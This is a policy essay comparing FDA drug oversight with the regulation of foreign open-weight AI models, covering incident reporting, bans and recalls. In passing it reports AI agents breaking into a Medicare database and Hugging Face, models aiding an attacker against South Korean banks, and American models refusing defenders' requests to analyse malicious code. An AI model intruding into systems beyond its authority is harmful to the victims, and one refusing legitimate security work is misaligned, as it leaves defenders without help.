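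Ball also described a working paper suggesting that some Indian plants were worse than they looked. When the FDA arrived unannounced at plants it had previously given long notice, the odds of its worst grade rose by nearly 250%. Together, these findings are a good reason to inspect and test older Indian generics first, but they don't justify telling a patient that a particular pill is 54% more dangerous. The authors don't want to end production abroad. The FDA knows where every drug is made, so it could investigate this itself, but ProPublica found that it did not actively track harm even from drugs it had exempted from import bans.

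### Which AI incidents developers must report

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's database. Three laws require some developers to report incidents, though only for the largest models:

| Law | Developers it covers | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
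| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Act's deadline for reporting these incidents is vague, but a voluntary code of practice sets specific ones, from two days for critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. No Chinese developer was on the code's first list of signatories.

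The Act also requires deployers of AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to tell the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring users to report incidents, but the EU has been moving to postpone the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

California's definition is much narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers stolen weights or loss of control that leads to injury, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A customer service model that gave one guest's address to another would not qualify. Members of the public can also send reports to the state's emergency office, but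 only about these incidents.

A foreign developer that only publishes weights can fall under the European duty, because the exemption for open models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. The American laws don't exempt open weights either, though a state would struggle to fine a company that does no business there. But the size thresholds exclude many cheap models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash probably falls below the European threshold, and California's is ten times higher. New York's revenue test would also exclude a small laboratory, though not a large company like Alibaba.

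### What the developer of a downloaded model can't see

All three duties depend on the developer finding out about the incident. A developer that runs its own service can usually find out, because it has the prompts, the replies and the customer's account.

Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer may see only a rising download count. It doesn't know who is running the model, whether they have removed its safeguards, or what they have connected to it. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives (*China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, 2026). If a company complained to Alibaba that Qwen had deleted its customer records, Alibaba would need the company's instructions, software and access settings to work out what had happened.

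Good records don't guarantee prompt reporting, though. Smalley (2026) writes in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare database, and that OpenAI took several weeks to tell the government. It then sent the notice to a generic public email address. OpenAI has since apologised and changed its rules to require faster notice.

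### Reports from deployers and hosts

A workable scheme for imported models would therefore have to start with deployers, who hold the conversation logs and receive the complaints. They would be the first to detect a leaked address, a wrongly refused refund or insecure code. A rule could give large deployers 15 days to report serious harm and let them report lesser faults in batches, as drug companies do.

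Each report should give the same details as an AI bill of materials, plus the host and the main settings. These details correspond to a drug's lot number. Most reports of deaths in the heparin scandal lacked a lot number, and investigators had trouble investigating them further.

Deployers will be reluctant to report their own failures, since a report may be used in a lawsuit. Drug makers have the same conflict of interest, but the law requires them to report. Aviation uses a softer method, in which American pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid some penalties. A mixture seems sensible for AI models, with a duty to report serious harm and protection for people who voluntarily report near misses.

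A large deployer can also calculate a true failure rate, because it knows how often it uses the model. Suppose Airbnb reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges handled by its customised Qwen and found six bad answers. The rate would be 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07% to 0.44%. At 80,000 exchanges a day, that would mean about 160 bad answers daily. But the rate would apply only to Airbnb's guests and its version of the model.

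A host serves many customers, so if a software update damaged a model's replies, it could notice complaints arriving from several companies at once, each of which might have blamed its own software. The host also has the token counts, but it often lacks permission to read prompts because confidentiality is part of what it sells. The Sentinel arrangement would suit hosts well. A regulator would send a query, and each host would run it on the records it is allowed to keep and return only totals.

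Hosts would be less reliable at spotting misuse. Hall reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. A host that reported every customer who submitted malicious code would have reported Hugging Face for investigating the attack.

Hosts' token counts don't measure total use because they leave out people who run the model privately. Suppose hosts served 10 trillion tokens of one model in a month, and a regulator received 50 incident reports from hosted and private users combined. That is five reports per trillion tokens if nobody ran the model privately, but only half a report per trillion if private users ran another 90 trillion. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so the regulator can't tell whether this model fails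 more often than another.

The PRR partly avoids this problem because it doesn't require a count of use. An analyst could calculate what share of the reports on one model concern leaked data and compare it with the share for other models. This method has the same weakness as the one in the kidney failure table. A month of headlines about Chinese models leaking data would raise the ratio even if the models' behavior hadn't changed.

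### Databases, repeated tests and other governments

The best-known public databases of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, and a monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both depend heavily on news reports, so they mostly pick up failures that are dramatic or that reach a court. Anyone can search them, which is an advantage over company logs. But journalists often name the product and leave out the model inside it, and a rise in entries may only mean that journalists have become more interested. The databases also have no count of how much the models are used, and no way to estimate it.

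Testing can continue after release. A regulator or a buyers' group could send the same prompts to every host each month and keep the results. This would be a cheap way to detect that a host had begun to compress a model or had replaced it, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. Repeating an old test on a downloaded file is mostly a waste of money, since the weights haven't changed, but the file should be tested again when somebody discovers a new kind of fault. CrowdStrike's finding about politically sensitive words, for example, was a reason to check models that companies had been using for months. Tests have a denominator, the number of prompts, but it gives only a failure rate per test question. Turning that into harm per day requires knowing what users ask and how often.

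Governments can pool their reports of harm. Drug regulators in more than 150 countries send reports to a World Health Organization programme, whose centre in Uppsala, Sweden, holds tens of millions of them. A reaction that appears twice in each of ten countries might escape every national regulator, but the 20 cases together could stand out. The American, British and Japanese AI institutes already test many of the same models, so they could start by exchanging incident reports, using the common format the OECD published in 2025.

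The most useful evidence may be the hardest to share, because police and intelligence agencies hold it. The House Committee on Homeland Security wants more sharing of threat information. Pooling reports also doesn't show how much the models are used in total. A country with a strict reporting rule will appear to have worse models than a neighbour that doesn't require reports.

### The South Korean bank breaches

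The attacks on South Korean financial firms in the autumn of 2026 are a hard case for any such scheme, because the attacker, not the victims, had the model.

The first breach came to light on 30 September. A week later, Smalley reported that at least seven institutions and 68,000 people had been affected. By mid-October the count had risen to 16 firms and 100,000 records, according to Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). By 5 November South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), had counted 40 leaks at 37 companies, with more than 470,000 records exposed and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026).

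So the victims' reports arrived quickly, and a regulator with authority over every bank could add them up. But the total is easy to misread, because it covers the leaks reported since 30 September and the FSC didn't attribute all of them to AI. Some of the increase probably came from companies checking their systems and finding older damage. Accounts of what was leaked also conflict. In October regulators said that the stolen records included names and resident registration numbers. In November the FSC said they included neither, although Shinhan Bank had reported that its customers' names were exposed, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

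The banks could not have learned from any of this which model the attacker used. CrowdStrike, a private company, found that out by examining files connected with the attacker's servers, and published its findings on 7 October. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) says that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, with help from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, which ran through Anthropic's Claude Code. A monitoring system limited to Chinese models would have missed part of the operation. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese, and nobody has confirmed the attacker's identity.

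The eye-drop outbreak was easier to trace because the bacteria in a patient's eye carried the same unusual genes as those in the bottle. A stolen bank record carries no such trace of the AI model used in the theft, so without the attacker's files the Koreans might only have suspected that AI was involved.

If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek would have had relevant records. If the attacker rented the model from another host, that host would have had them. If the attacker ran the weights privately, neither would have seen anything. Public accounts of the case don't say which it was. The three reporting laws wouldn't have helped much even if the banks had been in Europe or America, because V4.1 Flash is probably below all the computing thresholds and the known losses were far below California's $1 billion threshold.

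CAISI had already warned about GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September. That warning could give banks a reason to hurry, but it couldn't show when an attack would come. It would have been more useful for governments to share findings once the attacks had begun, because a bank in Tokyo or Singapore could have used the Korean findings within days.

The breaches can't show that V4.1 Flash is more dangerous than its rivals. That would require knowing how many attacks people attempted with each model and how many failed, and nobody collects either number. A cheap, popular model will turn up in more crimes than an obscure one because more people use it.

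Korean regulators found more problems they could act on at the banks than at any AI developer. Of the 555 financial firms reviewed by 8 October, 130 had security deficiencies, according to Park, including missing software updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. The FSC's chairman told parliament that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". The commission then set out to check 580 firms by the end of November. Fixing these deficiencies would help protect firms regardless of which AI model an attacker used.

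## Blocking and withdrawing a product

When a drug regulator decides a medicine is too risky, it can turn away new shipments and try to get back what companies have already sold. The FDA uses import alerts for the first and recalls for the second.

### How an import alert works

The FDA needs little evidence to block an imported drug. The law lets it refuse any drug that "appears" to break the rules, without finding a bad pill. A drug legally counts as adulterated if the factory broke good manufacturing practice, even if the pills are sound. The FDA can therefore block a drug because the factory did badly in an inspection or refused to let investigators in.

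FDA staff put the factory on a public list. Importers have to declare every drug shipment electronically, and when a declaration names a listed factory, border staff can hold the shipment without examining it. The importer usually gets about ten working days to show that the goods comply. If it can't, the FDA refuses entry, and the importer has 90 days to export or destroy the shipment. Listing the factory puts the burden of proof on the importer, so the FDA doesn't have to test each shipment, which it doesn't have the staff to do.

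To get off the list, the company has to convince the FDA that it has fixed the cause, using evidence such as repairs, new procedures and test results. If the problem was one contaminated product, a run of clean shipments may be enough. If it was the way the factory works, the FDA normally wants to inspect the factory again, and it has no deadline for doing so. The Indian company Wockhardt had factories under import bans in 2013, and they were still banned in August 2025, according to ProPublica.

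An import alert doesn't affect pills already in American pharmacies. The manufacturer has to recall those by telling wholesalers and pharmacies which lots to send back. The FDA can't order a recall of most drugs. It can ask for one, warn the public or ask a court to seize the stock, and companies usually cooperate before the FDA goes to court. A recall often covers only a few lots, and the factory can still ship more.

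### Drugs that the FDA let through

The FDA can also exempt individual drugs from an import ban. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that the agency had exempted drugs made at more than 20 foreign factories since 2013, nearly all of them in India. At least 150 drugs or ingredients had entered the United States from factories with problems such as mold, foul water or fraudulent test records.

The FDA had no comprehensive list of these exemptions, so the reporters reconstructed one from old copies of the import alerts. Two senior FDA employees who worked on drug shortages said they had never heard of the practice. A 2012 law required the agency to tell Congress each year how it had relaxed its rules to prevent shortages, but the agency didn't mention the exemptions until 2024, in a single footnote.

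The FDA didn't routinely test the exempted drugs. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three of the factories, citing about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. The drugs may not have caused the harm, and some patients made similar complaints about other companies' versions. But the FDA didn't look into whether there was a pattern.

The FDA defends the exemptions by saying that patients would otherwise have gone without the drugs. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre for most of this period, called the exemptions "a practical approach" and said the FDA couldn't force other companies to make drugs that earned them almost nothing. The FDA also required extra checks before the drugs left the factory, sometimes done by an independent laboratory or verified by an outside consultant. One former official said this made the odds of an unsafe drug "tiny".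 FDA inspectors were less confident, because the checks still relied partly on companies that the agency had banned for unreliable or deceptive testing.

The shortage argument is persuasive for a cancer drug that only one or two factories make, because a patient may well be better off with a dose of doubtful quality than with none. But it doesn't justify the secrecy or explain why the FDA left the testing to the companies. Woodcock conceded that regular testing "would have enhanced our confidence" but said it was expensive. She also said she saw no need to tell the public because the agency believed the drugs were safe. That reason is hard to accept because the agency wasn't testing them.

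### Eleven years at Sun Pharma's Halol factory

Sun Pharma, one of the largest suppliers of generics to the United States, makes injectable drugs at Halol in western India. In 2014, FDA inspectors found water dripping from the ceiling into buckets in a sterile area there. In letters obtained by ProPublica, Sun promised reform and listed more than 120 fixes. The FDA still issued a warning letter in December 2015 that called the factory's drugs adulterated, and Sun later pledged to spend $218 million on improvements.

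The FDA returned repeatedly and usually found problems. In December 2018 inspectors noted that Sun had corrected the earlier problems. A month later the company recalled 135,000 vials of vecuronium, a muscle relaxant used in surgery, because of glass particles. After another inspection found problems in December 2019, the FDA's shortage staff asked Sun to keep making the cancer drug doxorubicin.

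The FDA imposed the ban in December 2022, eight years after the first inspection, and immediately exempted more than a dozen drugs. In June 2025 inspectors returned and found dirty equipment and uninvestigated bacteria in test vials. The agency kept the ban and five exemptions, including one for vecuronium, the drug Sun had recalled because of the glass.

Sun says it has upgraded the factory and that it tests its drugs for safety. The FDA would not discuss the case. The record suggests that Sun had little reason to hurry, because it could expect to keep selling the drugs that were hardest to replace, whatever the inspectors found.

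ProPublica published its list of exempted drugs in August 2025, when five banned factories still had exemptions. The leaders of the Senate's committee on ageing then asked the FDA for a full list and each drug's market share, information that would show which exemptions a shortage could justify. The number of exemptions at each factory had been falling as the FDA judged that shortages were no longer a concern. Intas, whose bupropion was among the exempted drugs, went from more than 50 exemptions when the FDA banned two of its factories in 2023 to 24 by June 2025.

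### What happened when Intas stopped making cisplatin

Intas is also the best example of why the FDA hesitates. In late 2022 inspectors found that workers at an Intas factory had torn up testing records and poured acid on some of them. The factory made about half of America's cisplatin, a cheap chemotherapy drug for lung, bladder, testicular and other cancers. Intas stopped production, and in February 2023 the FDA declared a shortage.

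Doctors switched patients to carboplatin, a related drug, which then ran short too. When the National Comprehensive Cancer Network surveyed 27 large cancer centres that May, 70% were short of cisplatin and 93% of carboplatin. The cisplatin shortage lasted until mid-2024.

The inspection alone was enough to make the company stop production. The FDA banned imports from the factory only in June 2023, four months after declaring the shortage. To fill the gap, the agency allowed imports from Qilu, a Chinese manufacturer without American approval for the drug. Woodcock told ProPublica that the exemptions existed partly to avoid turning to a "totally unknown manufacturer, say, from China or somewhere", but here the FDA had to do something close to that.

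A regulator has no good options for a factory like this one. The FDA made its mistake earlier, when it kept approving products from companies with bad records until a few of those companies were too important to close. Woodcock said the agency knew which factories performed poorly but feared lawsuits if it refused their applications.

### The order to remove DeepSeek

The closest American counterpart to an import alert for AI is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. It also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026).

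Like an import alert, the order targets a supplier and doesn't require proof that a particular product has done harm. Under a 2018 law, a council of federal agencies reviews a supplier and recommends what to do, and then DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The first such order, in 2025, removed a Swiss cybersecurity company from intelligence systems. A supplier can respond before the decision and go to court afterwards, but it can't fix the problem and ask for a new inspection as a drug maker can, since DeepSeek, for example, would still be under China's jurisdiction after improving its model.

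The order also affects contractors. Under federal contracting rules, a company may not supply a banned product or use one to carry out an affected contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. A software firm that sells to the Treasury would therefore have to check what its suppliers use. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, says these third-party products are a major challenge to track. An agency that bought an assistant with an American name could be in the same position as Cursor's customers.

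Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days if they have a "compelling justification", such as the effect on essential work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, approves or rejects each request. The published notice doesn't say when the 60 days began. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public heard of the order. To avoid repeating the FDA's mistake, CISA should publish the exceptions it grants, without sensitive details.

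Most of the reasons DHS gives concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, where the authorities can demand access to them, and researchers found serious security flaws in its iPhone app. Those are good reasons to keep government data away from the service, but they don't apply to a copy of the weights running on a computer in Virginia with no connection to DeepSeek. For such copies, the order says only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes how this can happen through a flaw in a popular program for loading models, which let a malicious settings file run its own code. The same flaw would be a danger with a model from any country.

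The order's practical effect may be small. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says that the order covers 102 agencies, and that there were no public disclosures of any of them running DeepSeek. The order also names only one developer, so an agency could replace DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi and still comply.

### Restrictions outside Washington

Many governments restricted DeepSeek, mostly within weeks of the R1 model's release in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to it on their computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

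American states did much the same. Virginia's governor barred state employees from using DeepSeek on government devices and barred everyone else from using it over the state's wireless networks, as Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reported.

These restrictions mainly protect data that people type into a Chinese service, and they probably do that fairly well. They did little to limit access to the model's weights, so an Italian company that lost access to the app could still download R1 and run it in Milan.

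The EU has a broader power under the AI Act, which lets the Commission require a developer to restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding promises instead. A developer that ignores the demand risks the same fines as one that refuses to hand over information.

The Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting a system back from its users or disabling it. The Commission's power to demand a recall is weak for open models. DeepSeek could take its files off the internet if the Commission demanded it, but it could not disable a copy on somebody else's computer. National authorities can also order companies to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk. This may be more useful, because it can apply to the European business that sells a product built on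 the model.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A downloaded file of model weights can run without its developer's involvement. It has no licence server to contact, and without updates it works as well as it did on the day of its release. Cutting off updates therefore wouldn't amount to a recall, as it did for antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky in 2024, stopping new sales in July and updates in September, and antivirus software is nearly useless once it is out of date.

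Takedowns have failed even for weights that a company never meant to publish. In early 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people kept copying the file.

A closed model, by contrast, can be withdrawn from every user at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). This was faster than any drug company's recall, but it also cut off every American customer, though the order was aimed at foreigners.

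### What hosts, repositories and deployers can still stop

Hosts and download sites could still quickly end most ordinary use of a withdrawn model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act. A host can stop serving a model within hours, and its customers would then get an error message.

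Repositories such as Hugging Face can remove a model's download page and block new uploads of the same file by its hash. Altered copies would have different hashes, but a repository or host could look for them with Zhu and colleagues' ancestry tests, since it would have both sets of weights. Neither method would affect sites in China, where anyone could still get the original.

Deployers have to remove the copies on their own machines, so they need to know where those copies are. TechRepublic advises companies to keep an inventory of their models, listing each copy's location and owner. A regulator could then publish the name and hash of a faulty model, as the FDA publishes lot numbers, and a company with good records could find its copies the same day. The maker of a product like Cursor's would have to warn its customers.

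Withdrawal works best against faults that hurt the model's own users, such as insecure code or leaked data, because those users want to stop using it. It does very little about a model that is dangerous because it helps attackers, since they will keep their copies.

### Six months to replace one model

When a model is withdrawn, any product that used it loses a component. DoorDash told the House investigators that replacing one Chinese model, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. It also said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately, according to IANS.

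The House chairmen compare the problem to Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen argue that AI could be worse because a renamed model inside another product is much harder to trace than a radio on a tower.

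They are right that models are harder to find, but replacing one probably costs less. A carrier had to buy new radios and send crews up towers, whereas a company that changes models mostly has to adjust its software, repeat any custom training and test the result. DoorDash's answer suggests that this is often quick. But DoorDash has many engineers, and a hospital whose software supplier had built on a withdrawn model would have to wait for the supplier. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost for organizations like that.

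A sensible withdrawal order would therefore set deadlines by the severity of the fault. A model that leaked patient records would have to be withdrawn immediately, but one that wrote slightly less secure code could stay in use for six months with extra checks, as long as the regulator published the end date and didn't keep postponing it. The FDA's exemptions had no end date, and Sun was still shipping drugs under some of them two and a half years later.

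### The chairmen's argument for acting early

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Trump administration officials revived the idea of banning Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware (*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). Officials also discussed using emergency economic powers and sending warning letters to companies. The government had not imposed a blanket ban by the end of July, and in November it was still discussing disclosure rules instead.

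The two House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, which is far less than a general ban. Their best argument is for acting early. Warnings about Huawei, and later about the Chinese drone maker DJI, came early, but the government acted only after thousands of users depended on the equipment. The chairmen think the Chinese government wants users to become dependent on Chinese AI in the same way. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

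The chairmen also point to military links. A Chinese army tender in July required a cyber training facility to integrate DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers. These projects show that the models are useful to the Chinese army, which could download them like anyone else, but they aren't evidence that the army can control a copy in the United States.

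Dependence is also less of a concern with open weights than it was with Huawei. A company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for later versions. But it would fall behind as better models came out, and might then have to pay whatever the developer asked or bear the cost of switching.

### Distillation and Anthropic's position

Anthropic opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models". According to Just Security, Anthropic wants policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models, and safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The case for stopping distillation is serious. A developer that uses fraudulent accounts to copy abilities that cost billions to develop, and then gives them away, undercuts the companies that paid for the research. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Barring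 such models from the American market would remove some of the reward for copying.

Anthropic sells the models that Chinese developers are accused of copying, so it has an interest in these accusations, but proving them is the harder problem. Officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said the dates made it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect. A regulator would need much better evidence than this before removing a model that thousands of businesses use. It would also learn little about a model's safety from finding out whether the developer had copied another model.

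Just Security argues that companies with a complaint about stolen technology should take it to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. That would be a fairer process than a national security order. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's power over imported "articles" doesn't cover files sent electronically, so the commission probably can't block downloaded weights unless Congress changes the law.

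### Why many American companies oppose a ban

In July, 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others wrote in a letter, which the Atlantic Council quotes, that open models "strengthen competition" and keep the gains from AI widely shared. Some of the signatories would profit from open models, since Nvidia sells the processors on which people run them and Microsoft rents out computers. But OpenAI and Google opposed restrictions even though they sell rival models.

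Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents is the best practical argument against a strict ban. According to Just Security, after an American model refused to help, Hugging Face used a Chinese one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. Under a strict ban, it would have had to look for another model during the attack.

The case shows that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse their requests, but it doesn't have to be Chinese. An equally good American open model would have worked, as would a closed model with safeguards relaxed for verified security staff. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, meanwhile helped the attacker in South Korea. Taking these models away from law-abiding companies would hurt defenders more than attackers, at least until a replacement is available.

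### One test for every model

Just Security proposes a safety test for deciding which models to approve and which to withdraw, wherever they were made. It regards a rule aimed only at Chinese models as protectionism in disguise. Ideally, it would have a neutral international agency run the tests and every government accept the results. MacCarthy wants the government's risk review to include open models but calls banning them a terrible idea.

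Under a common test, a developer could get back on the market by fixing the fault, as a drug factory can. But a test can't rule out a planted trigger. If two models pass the same test, and a foreign government could have forced one of the developers to tamper with its model, a power company has some reason to prefer the other, while a restaurant choosing a booking assistant has much less. So the common test seems right for most uses, with extra limits based on origin for a short list of sensitive ones. The chairmen recommend something fairly close to this, apart from the testing of American models.

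### What American law would allow

Export controls are a poor tool for blocking or withdrawing a foreign model. They govern what leaves the United States, so Just Security finds the idea of "export controls on imports" puzzling. They also generally exclude published information. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule on advanced AI, which the Trump administration later dropped, controlled some closed weights but excluded public ones. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. A company's hosted service is one, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed, but there is no comparable way to shut off a file on a Chinese website.

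The Commerce Department acted against Kaspersky under a different power, which covers foreign technology that poses a security risk. It could probably use the same power to stop American hosts from serving a Chinese model. But the emergency powers law behind it has an exception for "informational materials", which helped to block the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Nobody knows whether a model's weights fall under that exception.

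Free-speech law adds more doubt. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections regardless. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. That reasoning may not apply to weights, which people can't read in the same way. But courts also protect the right to receive information from abroad, and a law against downloading weights would face a legal challenge.

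Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, raised the same free-speech problem in a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. He said a complete ban was impossible because the weights are freely available, and suggested restricting what government agencies and their contractors use. Such a rule is much easier to defend in court because a government has wide freedom to choose its own suppliers.

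## Paying for quality and for alternative suppliers

Inspections, tests and bans put pressure on drug makers, but they don't give hospitals or pharmacies a reason to pay more for well-made drugs, so a careful manufacturer can still lose orders to the cheapest one. Several American proposals try to fix this by changing what buyers pay for, and some hospitals have started doing so on their own.

### Why star ratings on pill bottles would probably fail

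At a Senate hearing in September 2025, several senators were interested in putting a quality rating on prescription labels, such as one to five stars based on laboratory tests. Studies suggest that patients would value this information, and the hope is that they would ask for better-rated versions of their drugs and pharmacies would then stock them.

Wosińska argues in her Brookings testimony that pharmacies would have no reason to choose better-rated versions of a drug, since insurers pay them the same for every version. Ordering a better version takes staff time and may leave the pharmacy with stock it can't sell. A patient who sees a two-star quality rating on the bottle can only take the pills or go without, and going without a heart drug is usually more dangerous than taking a mediocre one. Quality labels could therefore do harm unless insurers first paid pharmacies more for better drugs.

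This seems right, although some patients could take their prescription to another pharmacy. But four buying groups supply most of the market, so that pharmacy might well stock the same product.

### Ratings and long contracts for hospitals

Hospitals and pharmacy chains choose their manufacturers. In 2012 Wosińska and the FDA's Janet Woodcock proposed giving these buyers a measure of how reliable each manufacturer was. The FDA's Quality Management Maturity programme now assesses how well a factory manages quality beyond the legal minimum. The US Pharmacopeia and an industry group run similar schemes. More than a decade after the proposal, Wosińska described all three as early or pilot efforts whose effect on the market was uncertain.

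Better data may not change much. The organisations that buy for hospitals are already large enough to demand confidential information from manufacturers. But they earn money only when hospitals use their contracts, and hospitals want the lowest price. A hospital faces no penalty if it runs out of a drug because it chose an unreliable supplier.

Civica Rx, a non-profit that American hospital systems founded in 2018, vets manufacturers and then signs long-term supply agreements on behalf of its member hospitals. These agreements give manufacturers steadier orders and a reason to meet Civica's standards. Wosińska says members get a dependable supply, but she doesn't compare their shortages or defect rates with those of other hospitals. Members also chose to join, so they may already have been more careful buyers.

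### The Senate's plan to pay for reliable supply

In May 2024 the Senate Finance Committee put forward a bipartisan proposal that would pay hospitals to buy this way. It covers generic injectable drugs, which are the most prone to shortages. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay a bonus to hospitals and doctors who signed contracts of at least three years with reliable manufacturers. Buyers would also have to commit to substantial amounts and have a backup agreement with another manufacturer.

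The proposal would also remove a rule that discourages manufacturers from raising prices. A company that raises a generic's price faster than inflation has to pay the excess back to Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes. The same limit also applies to a discount programme that about half of hospitals use. It prevents price gouging, but it also stops a company from charging more to pay for better equipment. Hospitals worry about losing discounts. Wosińska replies that the sums are small for these drugs, though she thinks the proposal needs a lot of refinement.

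The bonus depends on knowing which manufacturers are reliable. Wosińska suggests avoiding that problem by paying when a manufacturer delivers the drug to specification. This is simpler than a rating and would work well against shortages. But it would not have stopped the contaminated heparin, which arrived on time and passed the official test. The proposal also leaves out the pills that retail pharmacies sell.

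### Tariffs and domestic factories

A tariff is supposed to make foreign drugs more expensive, so that American factories can raise their prices and expand. For generics, the same limits on price increases hinder this, as do hospital contracts that fix prices for one to three years. A foreign manufacturer that can't pass on the tariff has to cut costs further or stop selling the drug. Wosińska warns that the savings could come from maintenance, materials or quality control.

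Chinese drugs already faced a 20% tariff when she testified in October 2025, and no shortages had followed. That is weak evidence that a tariff on India, which makes most of America's generic pills, wouldn't cause shortages. A new American factory can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take three to five years or more to build and get approved, and investors don't know how long a tariff will last.

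Direct subsidies would at least pay for new domestic factories, which could automate more of the work and which FDA inspectors could reach easily. But the subsidies would have to continue, because foreign competitors would still be cheaper. ITIF's *Testimony to the Special Committee on Aging Regarding Foreign Ownership and Control* cites an estimate that making active ingredients costs 35% to 40% less in China than in the United States. Some Chinese producers have also cut the price of important starting materials by 40% to 50% in recent years. Wosińska would therefore spend limited money on essential ingredients, hospital injectables and chemicals that come mainly from China, and improve oversight of ordinary Indian tablets instead of replacing them.

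### Who pays when a cheap AI model fails

A guest who uses Airbnb's customer service assistant is much like a patient at the pharmacy counter. The guest didn't choose the model and can only accept the assistant or avoid it. Requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, as the Trump administration has considered, would give guests little more choice. Airbnb, as the deployer, is more like a hospital because it can compare models and switch.

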